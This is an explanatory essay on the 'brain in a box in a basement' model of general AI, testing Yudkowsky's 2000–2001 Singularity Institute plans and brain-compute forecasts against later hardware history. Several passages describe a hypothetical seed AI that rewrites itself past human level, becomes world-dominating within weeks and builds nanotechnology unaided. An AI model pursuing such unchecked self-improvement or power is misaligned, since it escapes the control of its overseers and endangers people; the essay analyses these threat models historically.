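# Small-team insight models of AI arrival, tested against the record since 2000

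## What is the small-team insight model of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines, mostly computer programs, that can do the things people need intelligence for. Nearly every AI program in use by 2000 did one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading printed text. General AI means a single system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can do. The small-team insight model is a rough account of how general AI would arrive, which several writers and programmers believed around 2000. They thought that computers were already fast enough or soon would be, that only the right design was missing, and that a small group of talented people could find it on modest hardware.

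The model's best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that began in 2000 with the aim of building such a system. He gave his plainest short account of the idea in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson at a trading firm, the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate* (2011), where he called it "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted taking from someone else. In his scenario, a programming team much like the hopeful ones of the time comes upon some deep new insights and adds them to what other scientists have published. The team works in a basement for a while and comes back with a program smart enough to reprogram itself.

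### Algorithms, networks and FLOP

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out, such as long division. A programmer can write out every step of a task by hand, or can write a procedure that learns the task from examples. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. It consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Those weights are the network's parameters, and training means finding good values for them. The computer runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then moves on to the next example.

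A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a network. Suppose a network has one million parameters and trains on ten million examples. Running one example through it takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to shift each parameter takes roughly another 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per example. Training therefore takes 6 × 1,000,000 × 10,000,000, or 6 × 10^13 FLOP. A desktop computer doing a billion FLOP per second, roughly the speed of a good one in 2000, would need about 17 hours. With ten times the parameters and ten times the examples, training would take a hundred times the compute, or about ten weeks on the same machine.

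The brain estimates that people quoted in 2000 were speeds, given in "operations" or "instructions" per second. For such rough figures, an operation or instruction is close enough to a FLOP. These estimates are guesses at the speed needed to run a mind. They don't cover how many FLOP it takes to train one, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Five claims

The model is really a bundle of claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

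1. A compute threshold is enough. Beyond some computing speed, usually an estimate of the brain's, hardware no longer stands in the way of general AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put that speed somewhere between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, set the bar far lower. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) he gave it as his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

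2. The missing part is design. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that McCarthy, his old adviser, used to put the shortfall at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In the Jane Street debate Yudkowsky guessed at about ten more insights, each the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

3. A few people can supply it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, at first thought the job too big for any one project and wanted a whole industry behind it. A note he added after the Singularity Institute opened replaced the industry with a private research team.

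4. Little human-made data is needed. With the right architecture a machine can learn from raw experience, and nobody has to hand it what humanity already knows. Yudkowsky's comparison was a human baby, only with much less built in at the start.

5. The first success runs ahead of everyone else. The mechanism here is what Yudkowsky named a seed AI, a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. It redesigns itself to be smarter, uses the added intelligence for the next redesign, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can build new tools of its own. Hanson understood him to mean that one AI could go from weak and unnoticed to world-dominating in a few weeks.

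Not many people held all five. McCarthy thought the hardware was good enough and ideas were missing, and concluded that nobody could predict when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky relied less on a single brilliant trick than the word "insight" suggests. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way an equation explains a planet's orbit. He thought a mind needed many specialised parts that depend on each other. Nine years later he sounded more optimistic about simplicity. In the same debate where he spoke of ten insights needed to build a general AI, he also suggested that "one or two" new architectural features might be enough to let it outcompete the world.

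The last claim can also be made without assuming self-rewriting. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, a modern defence of the basement scenario, expects a sudden and local leap whether or not the resulting program ever edits its own code, because he thinks a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" has yet to be discovered.

### Two rival views

Moravec (1998) drew a quite different lesson from the same brain estimates. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he held that AI programs improve at about the rate that AI researchers get faster machines. If so, one can date human-level AI mostly by estimating the brain's computing power and extending the trend of falling computer prices to the year when that much power becomes affordable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned similarly, but in a reply to Jaron Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he allowed about ten years after the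 hardware arrived for the software to follow, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain.

Moravec's view is easy to confuse with the small-team model because both involve a threshold of computing power, but they differ on what happens when computers reach it. For Moravec, more computing power brings abilities within reach one after another, starting with those that need the least, and he compared the process to water slowly flooding a landscape. On the small-team model, nothing need happen at the threshold. Someone might find the design that same year or twenty years later, and a later discovery would be more dramatic because the hardware to run it would already be widespread. A page from the Foresight Institute, *early retirement how soon*, describes the same choice between AI coming slowly, as Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power for a given price) allows,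 and somebody finding its "secret sauce" when processing power is already cheap and plentiful.

Hanson criticized both. In an exchange of comments with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), he asked whether the trend depended on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, he pointed out, one could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the few who were left.

Hanson himself expected AI to come from slow accumulation. In the Jane Street debate he compared a mind to New York. The city has badly placed roads and subways, yet a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents, because New York's power comes from the enormous number of people there doing particular things. Hanson thought a mind's power likewise comes much more from its content, meaning all its facts, routines and strategies, than from its overall architecture. He drew support from Douglas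 Lenat, who had written an admired self-modifying program called Eurisko and concluded from it that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. In Lenat's next project, Cyc, people typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. If building AI is mostly a matter of gathering content, many organisations will do it together over decades, trading improvements as they go, and no small team will get far ahead.

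Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, and plenty of knowledge about catching ants, but don't do science. Cyc had been collecting facts for years and, in his opinion, worked less well than Eurisko had. He also thought there might be master tricks for acquiring content faster, as the scientific method was for humans. Hanson granted that something important had changed between apes and people, but argued that one such change isn't enough. To overtake the whole world, a program that starts out knowing hardly anything would need many such improvements, close together, and he saw no evidence of that in AI research or in evolution. Most of the dispute is about whether such clusters of improvements exist, and in 2011 neither man had much data on it.

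### Why the model was reasonable in 2000

Most AI researchers agreed with the model's advocates, at least, that fundamental ideas were missing. McCarthy reported that only a few people expected to reach human-level AI by writing more programs of the existing kind and assembling vast stores of facts.

AI projects had also always been small. Yudkowsky noted that the people who built the field had planned for small projects on computers far less powerful than a modern pocket calculator. According to Moravec, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near one million instructions per second, because funding shrank and was split among more groups. A typical AI researcher of the late 1980s had a $10,000 workstation. The groups also didn't build much on each other's work. Yudkowsky observed that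 hardly anyone had reused the ideas in Eurisko, apparently not even Lenat in Cyc. A team that isolated itself would therefore have lost less than an isolated car maker, because AI had no large pool of shared parts.

There was also no general method that plainly improved with more hardware. Backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network's parameters, seemed unworkable for large systems. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand units but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose steeply with size. McCarthy went further, holding that if a computer needed a great deal of computation to match a person, its programmers had not understood the task.

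This was the weakest of the reasons, and there was evidence against it at the time. Moravec pointed to programs that read text and recognised speech, which had improved as machines got faster and had come to learn more and rely less on hand-written rules. Chess programs had gone from hopeless to world champion in forty years with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could examine. A defender of the small-team model could fairly reply that chess and speech are narrow tasks. But Moravec's history also weakens the general impression that hardware didn't help, because if AI programs ran on the same computing power for thirty years, hardly anyone had tested whether more would help.

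The most interesting argument was based on the size of the human genome. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, and Yudkowsky said in the Jane Street debate that at least 90% of this was almost certainly junk. Kurzweil, in Edge, took out the repetitions and arrived at 23 million bytes of useful information, which is less than Microsoft Word. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list, so the genome must contain rules for growing a brain that then organises itself through experience. If the rules for producing a general intelligence can fit in a few tens of megabytes, perhaps a small team could write such rules too.

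Bostrom also cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves of newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part became sensitive to visual features. He thought this suggested a fairly uniform learning system in which a region's job depends largely on its input, and that the whole brain might use as few as two or three learning rules.

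A common objection is that DNA is only a seed, which does nothing without a cell to interpret it, and that the cell's chemistry has complexity of its own. A good reply, from a LessWrong exchange under *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, is that a short seed can unfold into a huge, intricate pattern, like a Minecraft landscape, but finding one that produces a useful design requires a search. To get a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to describe, one would have to try something like 2^100 seeds.

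That seems right to me as far as the size of the design goes, but size was never the only question.

A short design can still be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the brain's. The genome argument also leaves out how much a brain must learn after birth before it can do useful work, which was Hanson's point about content.

### What would count as general AI

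Nobody in 2000 had an agreed test for general AI. McCarthy admitted that there was no solid definition of intelligence that didn't refer to human beings. He described the ultimate aim as programs that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people can. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. McCarthy thought a machine that passed should certainly count as intelligent, but that an intelligent machine could fail because it didn't know enough about people to imitate them.

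Other writers set different thresholds. Bostrom was concerned with superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. A seed AI can start well below human level, as long as it can improve itself. A program could pass Turing's test and still fall far short of Byrnes's standard, which requires an AI to write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. On that basis, he denied in 2025 that the chatbots of the time were general AI.

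A forecast that general AI will arrive by some year is hard to mark right or wrong because much depends on which of these thresholds the forecaster meant, and many never said. The component claims are easier to check, since one can look up how many FLOP went into the most capable systems, how much human writing they learned from, how many people built them, and how long the leader stayed ahead.

These checks are limited to systems that people have built. Even if every advance of the past quarter-century had taken a giant data centre, there could still be a design that needs far less computing power and that everyone has missed. Byrnes makes this argument, and offers the human brain as proof that such a design is possible.

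## What did the plans of 2000 and 2001 claim?

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, then twenty, published a plan for building a machine smarter than any human being. In *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told a mailing list that the target date was 2010, "assuming we get started soon". He used "Singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The plan runs to about 400 kilobytes and covers topics ranging from software patents to handling journalists. Its budgets, schedule and ordered list of programs to write make it unusually easy to check.

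The 2010 date was a deadline rather than a forecast. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, at about the same time, and he thought armies would probably use it to kill most of humanity, perhaps all of it. He wanted AI to arrive first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He also listed when he thought each technology would arrive without a special effort, with AI in 2020 and uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, in 2040. The missed deadline shows only that the project failed, which a sympathetic reader could blame on a lack of money. But the 2020 date was a forecast about the world in general, and it was wrong, because there was no seed AI by the end of that year. The kind of nanotechnology he feared did not exist by then either.

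### From a programming language to a mind

Yudkowsky worked out his sequence of programs backwards from the finished AI, which he named Elisson. He had already described Elisson in a design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he posted half finished in 1998 with the joking alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" (Yudkowsky, 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*). In the spring of 1999 he looked for easier programs that would lead up to Elisson.

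The easiest was Flare, a new programming language. Flare programs and data would both be written in XML, a text format that wraps each piece of information in a label. Anyone can add labels without breaking the existing ones, so a Flare program could carry notes about its own parts for other programs to read. Yudkowsky hoped to release a first version within six months to a year. He admitted that the project was "aggravated vaporware", with half a megabyte of notes and no finished design.

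The next step was Aicore, a framework for writing AI programs. Its basic unit was the "domdule", short for domain module, which would give the AI a feel for one subject, as the visual cortex gives people a feel for shapes. A domdule for cash flow would need data structures to represent payments and debts, and many small routines to detect simple facts about them, such as a similarity or a likely cause. The framework would then connect these facts to goals and, at its best, design something new to meet a goal. Aicore would include planning and prediction, so a programmer would only have to write the part about cash flow. An AI that had learned to look for anomalies in one subject could, after some practice, look for them in another.

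The first Aicore was to match or beat Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program, which Yudkowsky considered the only serious attempt at an artificial mind. It would not be intelligent, since its programmers would write most of what it knew and it would be unable to change its own architecture or learn new subjects unaided. But it would help people write and debug software, so companies would adopt it and their programmers would contribute domdules. Later versions would share what they had learned through a common store, the Planetary AI Pool.

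After some years of this, Yudkowsky expected a self-optimizing compiler. A compiler translates the code people write into processor instructions, which people find almost unreadable. Normally it works in only one direction. With enough domdules for understanding programs, an AI could translate both ways, turning any program in any language into Flare and back into fast machine code. It could do the same to itself, so it could read and improve all of its own code.

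Yudkowsky didn't expect the takeoff to start here, because he thought an AI that optimized its own code would end up as a superbly tuned version of the same design, full of coding tricks and unable to do scientific research. Getting further would take what he called a spark of creativity, which the Elisson project was meant to supply. Its programmers would take the best Aicore available and explain every part of it to the AI, from the low-level code to the reasoning behind the architecture. They would also give the AI the goal of thinking better and the means to judge whether a new design served that goal.

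The schedule gets vaguer towards the end. Yudkowsky allowed two to three years before Aicore did "something cool" and about four before it had many users. He admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". The remaining steps had to fit into the six years before 2010. He described all these development times as wild guesses. He was more confident about the research, writing that the ideas he already had were enough, though he was sure that "we'll look back on that in five years and laugh our heads off".

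### Adequate hardware and the last step

Once Elisson showed flashes of real intelligence and began to strain the machines it ran on, the next step would be to run it on "adequate hardware". Yudkowsky saw three possibilities. The institute might already have the hardware in its basement. It might need a supercomputer, which it could quietly rent for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. Or the hardware might not exist yet, in which case the team would continue its research and try again when someone built a much better supercomputer.

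Those three cases cover every possibility, so no result could have proved him wrong about hardware. In the third, he also concedes that the compute threshold might not yet have been reached. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only design was missing, and Yudkowsky's own plan included a good deal about keeping the chip industry healthy. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) had worried that Microsoft's programs were no longer slow enough to make people buy faster processors, and that Intel might therefore earn too little to build the hardware his AI needed.

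Yudkowsky was much more definite about the speed of takeoff. He thought there was very little chance that an AI would stop at human intelligence, because an AI near that level would keep redesigning itself and surpass it. Evolution had levelled off at human intelligence, but he saw no reason why a process that builds on its own results should level off at the same place. He offered as evidence the joke that Cro-Magnons are better computer programmers than Neanderthals. Elisson would then develop nanotechnology in a laboratory in the institute's basement, using a scanning microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He expected that to take a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most.

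In case nanotechnology came first, Yudkowsky proposed a fallback in which computing power would replace most of the insight. A "brute force" seed AI, designed in advance, would run on the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It would make up for its stupidity by searching through far more options, as IBM's Deep Blue had done against the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky was unsure whether anyone could reach human intelligence that way, but thought that evolution's success made it worth trying.

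### From an open-source industry to a private team

The plan of January 2000 relied on many programmers, except perhaps at the very end, when a small team might be enough. Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex" for a single project to build with the money it could realistically raise. A team working alone would spend it all writing and testing a few simple algorithms. He wanted Aicore to be open source, so that anyone could use and improve the code for free, and he wanted thousands of programmers to do so because it saved them work.

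The Singularity Institute was to pay for the core of this plan. It would need around $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years. At first, one programmer would work on Flare and Yudkowsky would work on Aicore. Yudkowsky thought a couple of dozen people could probably finish the project if they had unlimited time. He wanted far more to finish before the nanotechnology deadline, and wrote that it was silly to try to change the fate of the species on a shoestring. The last stage of growth in his plan had a budget of $100 million to $1 billion or more.

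Within months he had changed his mind. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, Yudkowsky (2000) released a new version of his design document on 18 May and announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 1 September he marked large parts of the January plan obsolete, explaining in a note at the top that the open-source method and the AI industry might be unnecessary. Instead, a private research team would build a seed AI in three stages, because a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible with fewer resources. He kept the old strategy in reserve in case the problem proved harder than expected.

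The only thing that had changed in the meantime was a theory on paper. No one had written a program that showed the job was smaller.

That autumn, the institute published its best guess on its website: its final-stage AI would pass human intelligence sometime between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending heavily on funding. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess was about 2008 to 2015, and that he had moved both ends outward until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. On the same web page, the institute rejected the view that general intelligence "will appear if we simply add enough data or computing power" and said its staff would have to work out each part of a mind and how the parts fit together.

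In January 2001 a member of a mailing list asked why the predicted date had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, answered that he used to imagine the whole human race networking its computers to build the seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network". A Beowulf network, or cluster, is a group of ordinary PCs linked to work as one machine, and university departments were building them at the time.

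Yudkowsky had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude, from 10^17 operations per second to between 10^13 and 10^14. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 200 steps in sequence each second. If a task naturally needs thousands of sequential steps, the brain has to squeeze them into a few by doing a huge amount of work in parallel. A processor running a million times faster can take the steps in order and waste much less computation. He compared the brain's method to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would also need massive parallel power.

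The argument is right that sequential tasks allow a saving, but it doesn't show how much of the brain's work is sequential, so the factor of a thousand or ten thousand is a guess. Even the lower estimate of 10^13 operations per second was hard to reach with a Beowulf cluster in 2001, since it would take ten thousand PCs running at a billion operations per second each. If processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, about 400 PCs would be enough by 2008, which fits his date.

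Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, asked where the write-up, funding and staff were. Yudkowsky (2001) replied the next day that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. The institute still had to get its tax exemption, make the design detailed enough for engineers to start on, raise money and find the engineers. He defended the computing estimate in a similar way, saying that his responsibility was to make his best guess from the best argument he had, whether or not anyone had reviewed it.

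The institute had received its tax exemption by April 2001. That July it launched the Flare project under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin, and according to Timelines it cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky was still telling his mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers.

| | Plan of January 2000 | Private-team plan, July 2000 to January 2001 | What happened |
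|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Target 2010, preferably 2005; about 2020 without special effort | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | No seed AI by 2020 |
| Hardware | A basement machine, a rented supercomputer or a future one | A Beowulf cluster; 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second for human-level intelligence | The institute never had a seed AI to run |
| Team | An open-source industry around a small institute | A private group of "highly intelligent engineers" | Still recruiting in 2003 |
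| Data | Modules and rules from many programmers, shared between AIs | A mind designed part by part; more data alone won't do | No library of modules |
| Takeoff | A quick jump past human level, then nanotechnology within weeks | A seed AI that improves itself past human level | The institute's design never got this far |
| First product | Flare within a year, a working Aicore in two to three | A design that engineers could start coding | Papers, and a language project that the institute cancelled |

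The right-hand column is weaker evidence against the small-team model than it looks. Yudkowsky made his dates conditional on money that mostly didn't come, and no team of engineers ever tried to build Elisson, so nobody found out whether the design would have worked. The record is better evidence that he badly misjudged his own progress. He believed that a theory of general intelligence had arrived, but a year later he had nothing that a hired programmer could begin to code. Anyone who reports being a few insights short could make the same mistake.

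### Other small projects

Others with similar hopes did write code. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician, ran a New York start-up called Webmind, which closed in 2001 when its money ran out. He and some colleagues then began again on a smaller scale as Novamente. Their design stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links, each with a degree of certainty, and several learning methods worked on the same network. One method reasoned with probabilities and another bred small programs by trial and selection. They hoped the methods would together do what none could do separately, which is close to Yudkowsky's view that a mind needs many interdependent parts.

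Novamente, a small company, got much further than the Singularity Institute had. Its programmers produced a large body of software between 2001 and 2007, but no general AI. Timelines relates that in 2008 it donated its code and designs to a new open-source project, OpenCog, which the Singularity Institute supported with a grant. Goertzel had become the institute's director of research in 2007. Google funded eleven interns to work on OpenCog in the summer of 2008. The institute then lost interest, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

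Peter Voss founded Adaptive AI in 2001 to build a system that would start with a small set of general abilities and learn from its own experience. The company's work led to software that answers phone calls to businesses. Voss and Goertzel contributed to *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection of designs from this community. Its editors accepted some purely theoretical papers because the work seemed likely to lead to technical detail in the medium term.

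Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer, started Numenta in 2005 on the theory that the whole neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs one learning algorithm. Bostrom had used the rewired ferrets to argue for the same idea. Hawkins had more money than the others and a definite biological theory, and Numenta published its algorithms and released its code. Its programs learned sequences and spotted unusual events in streams of data, but they did not become general AI either.

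These failures are stronger evidence against the model than the institute's, because these teams implemented their designs. Still, three or four attempts are not many, and most start-ups fail even when what they are trying to build is possible. The model's defenders also never claimed that the first few teams would succeed.

### What the first plan got right

Some of the January 2000 plan has aged well, especially the part about programming. Yudkowsky wanted to begin with software tools, while most people trying to sell AI at the time promised to replace human experts. He thought source code was "the natural domain of AI" and its "ancestral savannah". He argued that people have no part of the brain for code, so a human programmer is like a blind painter working pixel by pixel, whereas an AI could perceive programs directly. He expected the first useful products to help with debugging and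 the savings to be enough to create an industry. In the stage just before Elisson, most ordinary programming would consist of "taking an AI and telling it what you want, in natural language".

By the mid-2020s many programmers were working like that, and code had become one of the main things companies paid AI developers for. The systems they used were neural networks trained on enormous quantities of human-written code and text, with nothing like the hand-built domdule for source code in Yudkowsky's plan. They learned to understand English at the same time as they learned to program, whereas Yudkowsky had put natural-language programming near the end of his sequence and thought it could not come before the self-optimizing compiler.

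Yudkowsky was also right about scalable software, which he had defined in 1999 as software that produces qualitatively better results, not just faster ones, on a more powerful computer. That is a good description of the neural networks that came to dominate AI. But in his plan, scalable software was mainly a way to keep people buying computers, so that powerful hardware would exist when the real design was ready.

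Yudkowsky also asked why manufacturers didn't put a thousand simple processors on one chip, and answered that programmers wouldn't know how to use them. He hoped the self-optimizing compiler would solve this. Graphics chips with hundreds and later thousands of simple processors became the standard hardware for neural networks, but human programmers worked out how to use them without such a compiler.

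His January estimate that building a mind would take an industry and perhaps a billion dollars also looks much better now than when he dropped it. It was closer to the actual size of the job than the estimate he adopted in July. The industry that eventually did the work differed from the one he had in mind, because no nonprofit held it together and the largest companies kept much of their code private.

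### Why Yudkowsky stopped

The reason Yudkowsky later gave for stopping was unrelated to hardware or the size of the team. In 2000 he still assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to know what is right and act on it. By June 2001 he had seen that making a machine benevolent would take work, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out an architecture meant to keep an AI benevolent. The institute added this safety design and carried on at the same speed.

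Yudkowsky broke with his earlier thinking in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realizing that, to the extent the proposal was coherent, running the result would have killed everyone. He thought it would be vain to say he had almost destroyed the world, but he took no comfort from never having had any code to run, because he had intended to build the AI and turn it on. He had been telling himself that if his group slowed down to work on safety, a more careless one would finish first. He now saw that this could be true and everyone could still die, because even the best available project might not be good enough.

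He decided he had to say "I'm not ready" and go back to theory. He recalls that this was hard, partly because people trying to build general AI gave each other credit for having code, or at least for being ready to write some. He has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

The retraction is thorough but oddly selective. Yudkowsky withdrew his proposals because they were dangerous, which assumes that something like them might have run. He didn't conclude that a few people on modest hardware could never have built a general AI, and he was still defending the basement scenario against Hanson later in 2008.

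Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected to the new strategy in the comments under the essay. He thought that anyone trying to solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the safety work to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that did it first was unlikely to win the race. Another commenter replied that speed is worthless until a group knows its plan will end well.

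*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* draws a harsher lesson from these years, finding in his early work a tendency to make dramatic and overconfident predictions. It doesn't excuse the nanotechnology forecast as a young man's mistake, because very few people that age found an organization on such a belief and give years to it. It also concedes that its examples were the first that came to mind, not a full count of hits and misses. A defender replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that quieter people look better only because they never made large claims. Both can be right, because being early to an important question is a reason to read someone's arguments but little reason to trust their dates.

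The institute changed course more slowly than its founder. Its first official purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Timelines shows that the wording changed in 2007 to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and encouraging others to study it, and in 2010 to developing the theory of such systems. In a 2011 interview, Yudkowsky still described the last steps of his plan as finishing the mathematics, implementing it and running the AI. In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. Its new mission statement kept a clause about building a smarter-than-human intelligence "as necessary".

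MIRI moved to more engineering-heavy safety research between 2017 and 2020, and then made policy and communications its main work. By the end of 2024, it considered an extinction-scale catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI (MIRI, 2024).

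## Did reaching brain-level hardware bring general AI?

Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2005 and the top of Bostrom's range in 2018, but general AI did not arrive in either year. The estimates left out training, which turned out to take the most computation. Even so, people who predicted AI's arrival from hardware came closer than the Singularity Institute, which guessed 2008 or 2010.

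### Where the numbers came from

Moravec started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina handles about ten images a second, each of roughly a million points, and picks out edges and movement. A vision program needed around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10 × 1,000,000 × 100 instructions per second, or 10^9. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

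Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is the least certain step. Moravec later recalled that in the 1980s he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose tenfold. An attempt in the 1970s had given 10^12.

Moravec checked his 1998 figure for the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that figure, and the machine played roughly as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But an efficiency of a third or a three-hundredth would have been about as plausible, so the check adds little support for his figure.

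Bostrom based his estimate of the brain's processing power on its synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell signals to another. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits in each signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together, and he used Moravec's 10^14 as the bottom of his range. To match the brain with only 10^14 operations per second, programmers would have to replace each group of a thousand neurons with an efficient routine that did the same work. Bostrom conceded that they might learn to write such routines only after building a human-level AI without them.

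In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, based on 100 trillion connections each doing 200. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about twenty years. By 2005 he could use simulations of parts of the brain, which implied 10^14 to 10^15 calculations a second, and he used 10^16 to be safe. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^16 by 2025 on the existing trend, or around 2020 with some shortcuts. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

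The forecast dates depend as much on the assumed price of the hardware as on its speed. Bostrom estimated that the best supercomputer would reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for such a machine. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in the 2020s. He too expected supercomputers to be fast enough within about ten years, but thought nobody would use them to develop a humanlike AI. "Why tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human", he asked, when the world already had millions of inexpensive humans?

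In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it within thirty years for the past thirty years. He did not make his own estimate of the brain's computing power.

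Vinge also described a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than generally believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

### When the hardware arrived

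The dates of these crossings depend on number precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses for each number. The supercomputer dates below are based on Linpack, the test used for the TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers. Linpack has the machine solve a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The graphics-card dates use the manufacturer's stated peak speeds at the lower precisions that neural networks can work with.

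| Estimate | Operations per second | Forecast | First supercomputer past it | First consumer graphics card past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, also the low end for Bostrom | 10^14 | $1,000 computer in the 2020s; best supercomputer 2004 to 2008 | Blue Gene/L, March 2005 | 2018 at 16 bits, 2025 at 32 bits |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 computer, 2020 to 2025 | K computer, 2011 | None by early 2025 |
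| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer, about 2020 | Tianhe-2, June 2013 | None by early 2025 |
| Bostrom, high end | 10^17 | Best supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | Summit, June 2018 | None by early 2025 |

Bostrom's hardware forecasts were good. *NNSA/LLNL supercomputer breaks computing record* (2005) reported in March of that year that Blue Gene/L, an IBM machine at a US weapons laboratory, had reached 1.35 × 10^14 floating-point operations per second. Japan's K computer reached 1.05 × 10^16, according to TOP500's *November 2011* (2011). The American machine Summit reached 1.22 × 10^17 in TOP500's *June 2018* (2018), within Bostrom's window for the upper figure.

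Moravec's price forecast has also roughly held up. Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card from 2018, could do slightly more than 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, for about $1,000. The first gaming card to reach 10^14 with 32-bit numbers was the RTX 5090 of January 2025, at $2,000. With the 64-bit numbers used in the supercomputer test, the RTX 5090 falls short by a factor of about sixty. Kurzweil was too optimistic about price. In 2020 the best gaming card cost $1,500 and did under 4 × 10^13 operations per second with 32-bit numbers, less than a two-hundredth of his 2005 figure.

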